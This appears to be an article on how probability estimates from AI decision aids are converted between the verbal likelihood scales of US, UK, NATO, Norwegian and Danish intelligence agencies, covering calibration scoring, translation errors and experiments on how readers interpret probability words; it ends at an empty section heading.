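# Communicating probabilities from AI decision aids between allied intelligence agencies

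## How intelligence agencies state probability, and where a machine's estimate enters

Intelligence agencies write assessments, which are reports that judge what is happening or may happen from evidence that is usually incomplete and that an adversary may have planted. Few of these judgements are certain, so analysts qualify them with probability words such as "likely" or "remote chance", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. Many agencies keep a probability scale, an official list of these words with the percentage range each one covers. The lists differ from country to country, even though allies read each other's reports.

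Some of the probabilities that agencies state now come from AI decision aids, software that gives an analyst or an official an estimate or a recommendation. Many of the newest aids are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions. These models help to draft assessments, and the CIA has its first AI-written report. A model asked for the chance of a coup or a blockade will give a figure to two decimal places. An agency that wants to pass that figure to an ally then has to fit it into a vocabulary devised for human judgement.

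### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for senior officials, which called a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates that had steered the text through, described the aftermath in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman, whose staff had assumed considerably lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and was surprised to find that, although all of them had agreed to the sentence, the lowest had meant about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

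This is thin evidence, because Kent was recalling, some thirteen years later, an informal question to a board that had begun with eight members. But a survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, had a similar result. Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

As a remedy, Kent drew up a chart with Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board. They first tried to attach odds to 11 phrases but soon gave up, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no phrase could convey them to a reader. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and used only five levels of probability.

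| Kent and Foster's phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart has gaps. No phrase covers 15%, for example. Kent was also not wholly consistent about it, since a note for readers put "unlikely", a synonym of "probably not", at about one chance in four. He kept "possible" outside the five steps and reserved it for things that were neither certain nor impossible but to which the analyst could assign no odds. He forbade any modifier, which ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

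Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted because they thought artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though the military accepted it more willingly. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the agencies' attempts to express uncertainty, quotes Kent's recollection that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed the table inside the cover of its estimates.

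US and UK intelligence agencies still match words to bands of percentages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, prescribes seven bands in *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven, on a yardstick that goes back to one the country's Defence Intelligence staff developed in the early 2000s.

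Kent also found, within a single government, the difficulty that allies now face. Photo-interpreters had their own rigorous definitions, and by Kent's reckoning their "possible" matched his "probable" and their "probable" matched his "almost certain". Each group used its words consistently, but a reader who moved from one group's reports to the other's without a conversion table would still have misread these terms.

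### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Suppose that a language model gives a probability of 0.42 that a named port will be closed to commercial shipping within 90 days. This is a machine estimate, a probability that an AI system produces about a question of intelligence interest. It expresses a likelihood, which is how probable it is that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Agencies also attach a separate judgement to their assessments, called analytic confidence, which the UK government defines as reflecting how sound and stable the foundations of the likelihood are. British assessors rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or volatile the subject is.

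The same 0.42 could therefore carry any of the three ratings. The rating might be high if fresh imagery, insurance records and a well-placed source all suggest that closure is a little less likely than not. It should be low if the model had only two old news reports. An official should rely less on the second estimate and expect the next piece of news to change it more.

Language models use the word "confidence" differently from intelligence agencies. If a model's answer is marked "80% confident", that figure is its stated confidence, the probability it assigns to the answer being right. On a yes-or-no question, stated confidence converts directly into a likelihood, so an answer that the port will stay open, with 58% confidence, implies a 42% chance of closure. The figure is not a rating of the sources. An agency's "high confidence" has no percentage attached, and an analyst can properly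 have high confidence that the chance of something is 42%. When a British or American report attributes "high confidence" to an AI system, one reader may therefore take it to mean a probability of 90% and another may take it as a judgment of the quality of the evidence.

People confuse the likelihood and confidence scales even when no machine is involved. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, with information up to April 2019, US agencies had disagreed for years over what a confidence level measures. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. ODNI standards have forbidden that combination since 2015, but according to the paper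 the confusion continued.

A footnote in Kent's essay shows the danger of stacking qualifiers, though the essay does not deal with analytic confidence. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which is barely better than even. Kent thought that writers almost never intend this, and ruled that only the "likely" should count. An editor who lowers a model's estimate from 0.42 to 0.3 because the model's basis looks weak is making a similar calculation and hiding it from the reader.

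The probability and confidence scales are not fully independent either. The university paper illustrates this with two invented sentences. The first, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, with moderate confidence, is plausible. The second, that it will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, is nonsense because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty. If a model gives 0.97 for an event and the analyst cannot inspect the basis for that number, the analyst must write the nonsensical sentence, change the number or leave out the confidence rating. An estimate of 0.42 does not cause this problem, because a probability near the middle of the range is coherent even when the evidence is weak.

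In January 1976, Marchio recounts, DIA began to print percentages for the probability of a judgement alongside letters, A to C, for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 (about 17%) replied. A majority of those who replied liked the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters, and DIA dropped the letters that July. With so few replies, the people who cared most may be over-represented. Still, the trial suggests that readers who welcome a number may ignore the rating of how far to trust it.

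### How to score a source of probabilities

No single outcome can show that 0.42 was a bad estimate, because an event with a 42% chance may or may not happen. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, can be checked over a long record. About 80% of the judgements that a source puts at 80% should turn out true. If it puts 100 judgements at 80% and 62 prove true, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

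Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that do not. A perfectly calibrated source can lack this ability. For example, if a source gives 100 judgements a 62% probability each and 62 turn out true, its calibration is exact, but its estimates don't help the reader tell which 62 are true.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. For the source that always gives 80%, each of the 62 true judgements adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each of the 38 false ones adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is (62 × 0.04 + 38 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.268. The source would have scored better, at 0.25, by giving 50% every time.

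Expected calibration error measures only calibration. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the source had also put another 100 judgements at 60%, and 56 of those had proved true, the gap for that group would be 4 points. Averaging this with the 18-point gap for the first 100 judgements would give an expected calibration error of 11 points, or 0.11.

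The table compares three imaginary sources that judged the same 100 statements, 62 of them true. The last column measures discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the source states | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
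|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 100 | 0.18 | 0.268 | 0.50 |
| 62% for all 100 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 (54 true), 20% for 40 (8 true) | 0 | 0.118 | 0.86 |

The middle row shows why to be wary of calibration figures on their own. Its source has no calibration error, but its estimates would be almost useless to an official. Anyone who knows the top row's record can recalibrate it by replacing every 80% with 62%, which gives the middle row. No such rule can turn the middle row into the bottom one, because the middle row's estimates lack the necessary information.

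All of these measures need numbers. An agency that has recorded only "likely" and "unlikely" must first choose a percentage for each word, and the score depends partly on that choice.

### From the model to the allied reader

The port estimate changes form several times on its way to an ally, and its value can shift at each change.

A machine's estimate begins as internal confidence, a probability taken from the model's workings or from the agreement of repeated answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so an engineer can read off the probability of "yes", or ask the question 100 times and count the "yes" answers. The model generates the 0.42 in its reply as text, like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches the internal figure. If 31 of 100 repeated answers were "yes", the model would in effect have produced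 two probabilities for the port, 0.31 and 0.42, and the analyst would ordinarily see only the second.

A person or the model itself then turns the number into a word. Fischhoff (2011) notes in *Communicating About Analysis*, a review for the US National Research Council, that people prefer to receive numbers but to give words, which are easier to produce. A model can produce numbers just as easily as words, so ease is a weaker reason for it to use words. The UK government prefers words because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and numbers would make them look more precise than they are. The same concern applies to a model's estimate of 0.42, because a model that has read the same reports as the analyst has no more quantitative data than the analyst had.

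An estimate of 0.42 is "chances about even" on Kent's chart, "unlikely" on the current American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Sometimes a language model supplies the word itself. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, written by a former US analyst for The Cipher Brief, suggests asking a language model for the likelihood of an event and comparing the result with the analysts' finding. Asked about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, and given the writer's proposed four-step scale, ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". Kent had reserved "possible" for cases where no odds could be given. The writer also recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the official framework, so even a word that appears on the scale may not carry the scale's meaning.

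The next step is a summary, a translation, or both. The 0.42 is the probability that one port will close to commercial shipping within 90 days, and a summary can easily omit one of these details. Omitting the period does the most damage. If the risk is the same every day, a 42% chance over 90 days is about 17% over 30 days and about 89% over a year. Without a date, "The port is unlikely to close" is wrong for a reader planning a year ahead, even though every word in it came from the original.

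Last, the allied reader has to interpret the word. Kent worried that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended, and the distortion is greater for a two-in-five chance of losing a port. Differences between national scales can add to the misunderstanding. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45% in an American report but only about 25 to 35% in a British one, so a British analyst who reads the American word by the British scale will infer a range that excludes 0.42.

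## The written probability scales of allied agencies compared

The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Denmark publish the percentages behind their probability words, and a NATO doctrine text does the same for reports to the alliance's commanders. The table lists similar words side by side, from least to most likely. Norwegian and Danish terms appear in the original language, followed by each agency's own English translation.

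| United States | United Kingdom | NATO | Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | no term | no term | no term |
| very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: about 10–20% | highly unlikely: below 10% | svært lite sannsynlig (highly unlikely): below 10% | usandsynligt (highly unlikely): below 10% |
| unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: about 25–35% | unlikely: 10–40% | lite sannsynlig (unlikely): 10–40% | mindre sandsynligt (less likely): 10–40% |
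| roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | even chance: 40–60% | mulig (even chance): 40–60% | muligt (possible): 40–60% |
| likely / probable: 55–80% | likely or probable: about 55–75% | likely: 60–90% | sannsynlig (likely): 60–90% | sandsynligt (likely): 60–90% |
| very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: about 80–90% | highly likely: above 90% | meget sannsynlig (highly likely): above 90% | meget sandsynligt (highly likely): above 90% |
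| almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | no term | no term | no term |

ODNI gives American analysts two sets of terms for the same seven bands, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". The British terms are those of the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets common analytical standards in the UK government. Norway's percentages come from the Police Security Service (PST) assessment of threats to public gatherings, *Trusselvurdering* (2026), and its English terms from PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026). The Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE in Danish, DDIS in English) prints its scale at the back of *Efterretningsmæssig Risikovurdering 2025* (2025) and of the English edition, *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025).

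The NATO bands are the least certain entry. They come from a ratification draft of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, which NATO published in June 2016. One standards catalogue marks the 2016 edition as inactive and lists restricted versions dated November 2021 and May 2022, while another still shows the 2016 agreement that covers the doctrine as current. The dated entries are better evidence, so the edition in force is probably restricted. But Norway and Denmark printed the same five ranges in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that NATO has kept them.

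PST also limits the Norwegian scale to politically motivated violence, meaning extremism. Its chapter on foreign states uses "likely" and "may" too, but without stated ranges. PST's percentages would therefore not apply if a foreign navy closed the port in the running example.

### Shared edges and gaps

Adjacent bands on the American scale share endpoints, so an estimate of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and the standards contain no rule for choosing between them. NATO's bands overlap in the same way at 40% and 60%. The American scale also runs only from 1% to 99%. A human analyst would seldom want to go beyond those limits, but an AI decision aid can easily produce an estimate of 99.7%, which the analyst then has to lower to 99%.

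The British scale has no words for the ranges between about 5 and 10%, 20 and 25%, 35 and 40%, 50 and 55%, 75 and 80%, or 90 and 95%, which together cover 30 of the 100 percentage points. Defence Intelligence (2023) explains that these gaps avoid a false impression of accuracy. This makes sense for an analyst who weighs the evidence and then picks the nearest word, without ever having a figure such as 0.37 in mind. But a machine estimate starts as a figure, and if such estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about three in ten would fall between two British words.

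Most of the British limits are approximate, so an assessor could round 0.37 down to "unlikely" or up to "realistic possibility". An assessor can only round 0.52 up, to "likely or probable", because "realistic possibility" must be below 50%. The British scale has no term for exactly even odds.

### One estimate under four sets of terms

The next table converts seven machine estimates. NATO and Norway share a column because their English terms are identical.

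| Estimate | United States | United Kingdom | NATO and Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | very unlikely | gap | highly unlikely | highly unlikely |
| 0.22 | unlikely | gap | unlikely | less likely |
| 0.42 | unlikely | realistic possibility | even chance | possible |
| 0.52 | roughly even chance | gap | even chance | possible |
| 0.58 | likely | likely or probable | even chance | possible |
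| 0.85 | very likely | highly likely | likely | likely |
| 0.93 | very likely | gap | highly likely | highly likely |

No row has the same word throughout. All five scales agree on a term only between 60 and 75%, where the word is "likely".

The most dangerous conversion is in the row for 0.85. A British assessor would call this estimate "highly likely", but NATO uses that phrase only above 90% and would call 0.85 "likely". An officer at a NATO headquarters who applied the alliance's table to the British sentence would therefore infer a probability above 90%. The British range for the phrase ends at about 90%, so the two ranges do not overlap. "Highly unlikely" has the same problem, since it means about 10 to 20% in Britain and less than 10% at NATO. At the low end the error is large in proportion, since an 18% risk to the port would look like a risk of under 10%.

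The boundaries also affect how updates look. ODNI requires reports to explain how a judgement has changed since the last one. If a model's estimate for the port moves from 0.44 to 0.46 overnight, the American word changes from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", and the analyst has to explain a change that may be noise. The British, NATO and Danish words stay the same. If the estimate falls from 0.44 to 0.21, a real change, the American word is still "unlikely".

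### An American "unlikely" by way of London

Suppose a model gives a 0.42 probability that a port will close within 90 days. The American analyst writes only that the port is "unlikely" to close in that period, and a British assessor repeats the sentence in a paper for a NATO headquarters.

| Reader | Range for "unlikely" | Midpoint | Includes 0.42? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 20–45% | 32.5% | yes |
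| London | about 25–35% | 30% | no |
| NATO headquarters | 10–40% | 25% | no |

A NATO reader who takes the middle of the band ends up at 25%, 17 points below the model's figure, though nobody has made a visible mistake. If the headquarters sends the sentence back to Washington, the word is still "unlikely", so the American analyst has no reason to suspect a discrepancy.

A more careful British assessor would look up the American range and convert it, but would still get the wrong term for the port. If American "unlikely" judgements were spread evenly over their band, 40% would fall in the British "unlikely", 20% in "realistic possibility", and 40% in the gaps on either side of "unlikely", so the best single guess would still be "unlikely". Under the same assumption, converting directly from the American scale to NATO's works better, with 80% in NATO's "unlikely" and 20% in its "even chance",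 but the port is again in the minority.

The result is different if London passes on the number with the word. It receives 0.42 and sends the headquarters both the figure and the term "realistic possibility", and the headquarters writes "even chance". Each term is correct on its own scale. The earlier version lost information because the number was dropped at the first step, and no conversion table could have restored it.

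### Changes of language

Denmark publishes its assessments in Danish and English. "Usandsynligt" literally means "unlikely", but the official English translation is "highly unlikely", which matches the term's range of less than 10%. A language model summarising the Danish text in English could easily choose "unlikely", which a NATO reader would take to mean a probability between 10 and 40%.

The next term up, "mindre sandsynligt", can mislead even in the official English version. DDIS's *Assessment of the hybrid threat to Denmark* (2025) says it is "less likely" that Russia will, in the current circumstances, carry out destructive cyber attacks meant to cause severe and widespread disruption. The phrase means a probability of 10 to 40%, but English readers will wonder what the comparison is with, and may conclude that the danger has fallen. The document includes a key to its threat levels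 but no probability scale, so readers cannot check the meaning there.

Norwegian and Danish have almost the same word for the middle band, but the two governments translate it differently. Norway's "mulig" becomes "even chance", while Denmark's "muligt" becomes "possible". When PST judges it "mulig" that Islamist and right-wing extremists will attempt terrorist attacks in Norway in 2026, it means a chance of 40 to 60%, which an English reader would hardly infer from "possible". The judgement also covers two groups. If each has a 40 to 60% chance of making an attempt, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is 64 to 84%. That is "likely" or close to it on any of the scales, so a summary that merged the groups and kept the same word would understate the risk.

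A translation can keep the probability word but change the event it describes. The Danish original of the October 2025 assessment, *Vurdering af den hybride trussel mod Danmark* (2025), says it is highly likely that Russia *is trying*, through its hybrid attacks, to move the threshold for NATO's collective defence. The English version says it is highly likely that Russia *will use* such methods to probe and move that threshold. This turns a judgement about present intentions into a forecast, with the same probability of 90% or more. Similarly, the Norwegian explanation of PST's probability words refers to the probability of an *attempted* terrorist act, while the English one refers to the likelihood of an attack. The two can differ considerably if police foil many attempts.

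Unlike most scales, the DDIS scale defines its time phrases. "Very short term" is a few months, "short term" is up to two years, and "medium term" is two to five. The port estimate covers 90 days, so it falls in the very short term. If an editor cut "very", the estimate would appear to cover up to two years. At a constant daily risk, a 42% chance over 90 days corresponds to about 99% over two years, so the wording for a Danish reader should then change from "possible" to "highly likely".

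Threat levels are another source of false equivalence. DDIS rates the sabotage threat to the Danish armed forces as high, meaning that someone has the capacity for an attack and is planning one, or has already attempted one. PST rates the severity of the terrorism situation on a five-step scale that also accounts for potential damage and the authorities' ability to respond. Neither scale has percentages, so a program that turned a "high" threat into "highly likely", or a "moderate" one into 50%, would assign a probability with no basis in the scale.

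### What the rules do to "I am 80% confident"

Suppose a model outputs "I am 80% confident that the port will stay open for the next 90 days." For a yes-or-no question, this is a likelihood of 0.80. An American analyst cannot report the figure alone, because the standards require one of the official terms for any likelihood, though they do not forbid adding a number. Since 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", the analyst must choose one of them.

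The word "confident" should also be removed. ODNI's ban on putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence refers to ratings such as "high confidence", so a literal reading might allow "80% confident", but the phrase would still suggest a rating of the evidence that nobody has made. A version that follows the rules needs two sentences: "The port will very likely stay open for the next 90 days. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on two press reports." The model's figure supplies only the first. ODNI also asks for the causes of uncertainty, the assumptions behind the judgement and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it, and a percentage gives none of these.

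American analysts are strongly encouraged not to mix terms from the "likely" and "probable" rows of their scale, and a report that does so must include a disclaimer that the terms mean the same. A writer who varies words for style can mix the rows by accident, as can a model that condenses six reports whose authors chose different rows. The British yardstick avoids this problem by treating "likely" and "probable" as one term. "Highly likely" appears in the other four scales but in neither American row.

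In London the 80% becomes "highly likely", and under the UK government's guidance the word replaces the number, for reasons of false precision that experiments on readers have since tested. The rating of analytic confidence then needs a separate evaluation on three criteria:

- *Information base*: an assessor can judge the sources only if the model lists what it had read.
- *Analytical rigour*: this is the hardest to rate for a machine, because the reasoning that a model writes out may not be the process that produced the figure.
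- *Complexity and volatility*: these belong to the subject, so the assessor can rate them without any help from the model.

A supporting statement must then explain the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how confidence could be increased. These requirements are the same whether the model gave a probability of 80% or 55%.

NATO's definitions put more weight on corroboration. High confidence requires good information and evidence from multiple collection capabilities, such as imagery and intercepted messages. Low confidence applies to fragmentary information or sources of dubious reliability. If an engineer asks a model the same question 100 times and it answers "open" 80 times, the agreement may look like corroboration, but all 100 answers could rest on one intercept. The doctrine also warns against circular reporting, in which a unit's own intelligence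 comes back to it as apparent support from another unit. NATO also grades single items of information with words such as "probably true" and "improbable", which have no percentages attached. A model that learned from the American scale to read "improbable" as 20 to 45% would misread the NATO grade.

Denmark draws the line between likelihood and confidence less sharply. Its five terms express the "level of certainty" in an assessment, and the estimate depends on the strength of the information and the complexity of the subject. These are close to two of the three things that British assessors rate separately. A Danish "possible" may therefore already reflect thin evidence, and a British assessor who attached "low confidence" to it could be counting the same weakness twice. DDIS describes its probabilities as estimates, not calculated statistical probabilities. That description fits an 80%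 that a model writes in a sentence better than an internal confidence that software computed, and a Danish reader could not tell which of the two the figure was.

### Two answers on the origin of COVID-19

In March 2025, German newspapers reported that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had in 2020 put the probability that COVID-19 came from a laboratory at 80 to 95%. In January 2025, the CIA had said publicly that it judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

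The German answer, as reported, has a range of probabilities but no confidence rating, while the American answer has a confidence rating and a direction but no range. "More likely" than the only alternative could mean 55% or 90%. The two services agreed if the CIA meant 90% but were at least 25 points apart if it meant 55%, and the CIA's statement doesn't show what probability it meant. An official who mistook "low confidence" for a low probability would have wrongly concluded that the CIA doubted the laboratory theory while the Germans believed it, when both leaned towards it. The CIA's statement also put the confidence rating and the likelihood in a single sentence, which ODNI forbids in analytic reports, although a statement to the press is not one.

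In *German Intel Assessment Compared to US Agencies* (2025), the commentator Gilles Demaneuf compared the figures with the American scale. By his account, the BND reached 50 to 80% from public information and 80 to 95% after adding classified material. The higher range is exactly the American "very likely". The lower one starts five points below the American "likely", and Demaneuf could not identify the scale behind it. Neither range matches a NATO band, and 80 to 95% overlaps both "likely" and "highly likely". This is one person's reading of press reports, and the match with the American band may be a coincidence. The two-stage result would still be useful to an ally, because it shows how much the classified material added to what anyone could infer from public information.

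The same comparison lists divisions inside the American government. The FBI judged a laboratory accident most likely with moderate confidence, the Department of Energy later did so with low confidence, and four other agencies leaned the other way, also with low confidence. An AI system combining these views with the German one would have to choose a percentage for each American agency, and those choices would largely determine the result.

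### Official words and the words analysts use

Writers do not always follow these scales. In its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, PHIA expects every member of the profession who does all-source assessment, which combines different kinds of reporting, to use the yardstick in their products. This does not cover the single-source reports that an AI system might also read. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of language to express uncertainty, do not use all the phrases on the official lists, and may use some of them differently from how the lists prescribe. A table converting one national scale to another is correct only for writers who follow the scales. It would also mislead a model that had learned its vocabulary from old assessments.

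PHIA used academic research to choose words and ranges that would match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Experiments can test whether they do.

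## Experiments on readers: words, numbers, or both

To test a probability word, most researchers ask volunteers to read a sentence that contains it and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. The researchers then compare those estimates with the range on the official scale. For the port, such an experiment would show what probability readers infer from "unlikely" when the writer used it to express 0.42.

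### Printing the range beside the word

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two for each of "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One of four randomly assigned groups saw only the words. The second could open the full scale in a separate window, the third could see the word's numerical range by moving the mouse over it, and the fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

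Their main measure was overlap, which is the number of percentage points that the reader's range and the official range share, divided by the total number the two ranges cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. This measure gives lower scores to readers whose ranges are narrower than the official one, even if they fall within it. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 25 to 35% is inside the American range of 20 to 45% but scores only 40%. The table therefore also gives the share of best estimates that fell within the official range.

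| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates within range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Scale in a separate window | 39% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The separate window helped so little mainly because people rarely opened it. Only 47% of that group opened it at all, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. An agency that prints its scale at the back of a report, as the Danish service does, should expect many readers to rely on their own sense of the words. Brackets worked much better, but about 18% of best estimates still fell outside the range the reader had just seen.

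*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes an experiment that tested numbers without words, which Wintle and colleagues had not done. The 1,202 online participants read an invented forecast about displaced civilians that used NATO's scale and contained the word alone, the word with its range, or the range alone. Overlap, here the share of the reader's own range that lay inside the official one, averaged 40% for the word alone, 72% for the word with its range and 75% for the range alone. The small difference between the last two could easily be chance, so there was no clear sign that adding the word to the range changed how well readers understood the probability.

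Mandel and Irwin would drop the words, partly because the bracketed ranges are ambiguous. In "the port is unlikely (20–45%) to close", the range only defines "unlikely", but a reader could take it as the analyst's own margin of uncertainty about this port. An analyst who starts from a model's estimate of 0.42 knows that it is near the top of that band, but the reader can't tell this from the bracket. A range without a word, such as "35 to 50%", could only mean the analyst's own uncertainty.

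### Scales built from readers' usage

Another option is to fit the scale to how readers already interpret the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. The ratings for each phrase form a curve that peaks at the probability that fits it best. The researchers averaged the curves and gave each phrase the range of probabilities where its curve was higher than any other phrase's.

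They then tested the new ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the analysts' readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the scale that British Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the analysts' usage was closer to the American scale than to their own. A simpler method that used only the best-fitting value for each phrase reached 58%, so the gain came from using the full curves.

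The samples were small, and the measure favours wide ranges, which include more people's interpretations of a phrase but tell the reader less. Britain has since changed its scale, and "realistic possibility", which then covered 25 to 50%, now starts at about 40%. The American ranges are still those that Ho and colleagues tested. Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public, whose usage fitted the American scale better than the analysts' had.

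In the Canadian ratings, "very likely" and "almost certainly" had nearly identical average peaks, at 83% and 84%, although the American scale separates them at 95%. An analyst who switched from the first phrase to the second because a model's estimate had risen from 0.93 to 0.97 would probably convey no change to readers. "Remote chance" peaked at 23%, above "very unlikely" at 19%, which reverses their official order.

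*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested the current British terms on 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets who were not native speakers of English, and found the same reversal, but stronger. Each participant saw a chart that linked 12 people to an insurgent group, with a probability word on each link and no percentages, and marked how likely each person was to be a member.

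| British term | Median reading | Official range |
|---|---|---|
| remote chance | 30% | above 0 to about 5% |
| highly unlikely | 10% | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | 30% | about 25–35% |
| realistic possibility | 60% | about 40% to below 50% |
| likely | 70% | about 55–75% |
| highly likely | 85% | about 80–90% |
| almost certain | 95% | about 95% to below 100% |

Five of the seven medians are inside the official range, which is fair for readers who had no scale to consult. The median for "remote chance" is far outside it, and individual readings ran from 5 to 65%. The error over "realistic possibility" matters more for the port, because that phrase is the correct British term for 0.42 and the typical Dutch reader took it to mean that the event would probably happen.

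Dhami and colleagues also tried replacing words with links of varying darkness and thickness, which did no better overall. Most people took darker or thicker links to mean higher probabilities, but 19% took darker links to mean lower ones.

The trouble with "realistic possibility" extends beyond the Dutch. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers to such phrases. Answers for "realistic possibility" varied the most, from 10% to near certainty, with an average just over 50% (BBC, *How likely is 'likely'?*, 2026). Most people put "remote chance" between 1 and 10%, so the Dutch reading of that phrase may be due to the language or the task. The quiz-takers were self-selected, and the published spread may also be too small for some phrases. According to the data description in *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026), he removed answers more than four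 standard deviations from a phrase's average, to exclude people who had, for example, misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". That makes sense for measuring what a phrase means, but it leaves out mistakes that a tired official could also make.

### What else moves a reading

Readers' interpretations of negative probability words vary more than their interpretations of positive ones. In the Wintle experiment, the standard deviation (spread) of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". "Unlikely" had the worst overlap of the four. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive phrase makes people think of reasons why the event would happen, while a negative one draws attention to the event not happening, without saying what would happen instead. Another possibility is that people notice events more than non-events, and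 so get less practice judging what "unlikely" should mean.

Two phrases for the same probability can also lead to different decisions if one draws attention to an event happening and the other to it not happening. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", though other participants had given the two phrases the same probability. The official scales differ in this way at 0.42, where the American term, "unlikely", draws attention to the port staying open and the British term, "realistic possibility", draws attention to its closure. Two officials who both know the correct ranges could still form different impressions of the same estimate.

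People tend to take a word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe than when it is neutral, according to earlier research outlined in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*. Ho and colleagues give a medical example, in which "unlikely" may mean different probabilities for the side effects of a common painkiller and for those of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease. By the same logic, an official may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when the subject is a nuclear test than when it is a change of trade minister.

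Context also includes the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen anyway. A reader who knows that major ports almost never close may take "unlikely" to mean 5%, while one who has just watched two neighbouring ports shut may take it to mean 40%. Training doesn't remove such effects. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters who learn fixed numbers for their terms still vary when the context changes. None of the intelligence experiments described here varied the base rate while readers had the official scale in view, so the size of the effect for an allied reader is unknown.

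Readers' estimates also drift towards 50%. Wintle and colleagues found that people overestimated the lowest terms and underestimated the highest, though brackets reduced the scatter at both ends. The drift was far stronger in the NATO experiment. Participants had just read the alliance's terms, yet those who saw only the word gave a median of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". They were at least six times as likely to answer 50% as those who saw only the range. Some of them probably meant "I don't know". The forecast was also about whether *half* of the civilians would survive, which may have suggested 50% to people who saw no other number.

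The pull toward 50% is not uniform, however. In the Wintle experiment, readers on average took "unlikely" in a sentence to mean 29% and "likely" to mean 73%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the American ranges (32.5% and 67.5%). Those volunteers had earlier signed up to hear about a research project, so they may have been more attentive than a paid online panel. It's hard to predict which way a reader will err on an estimate of 0.42, which is already close to 50%.

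### Who the readers were

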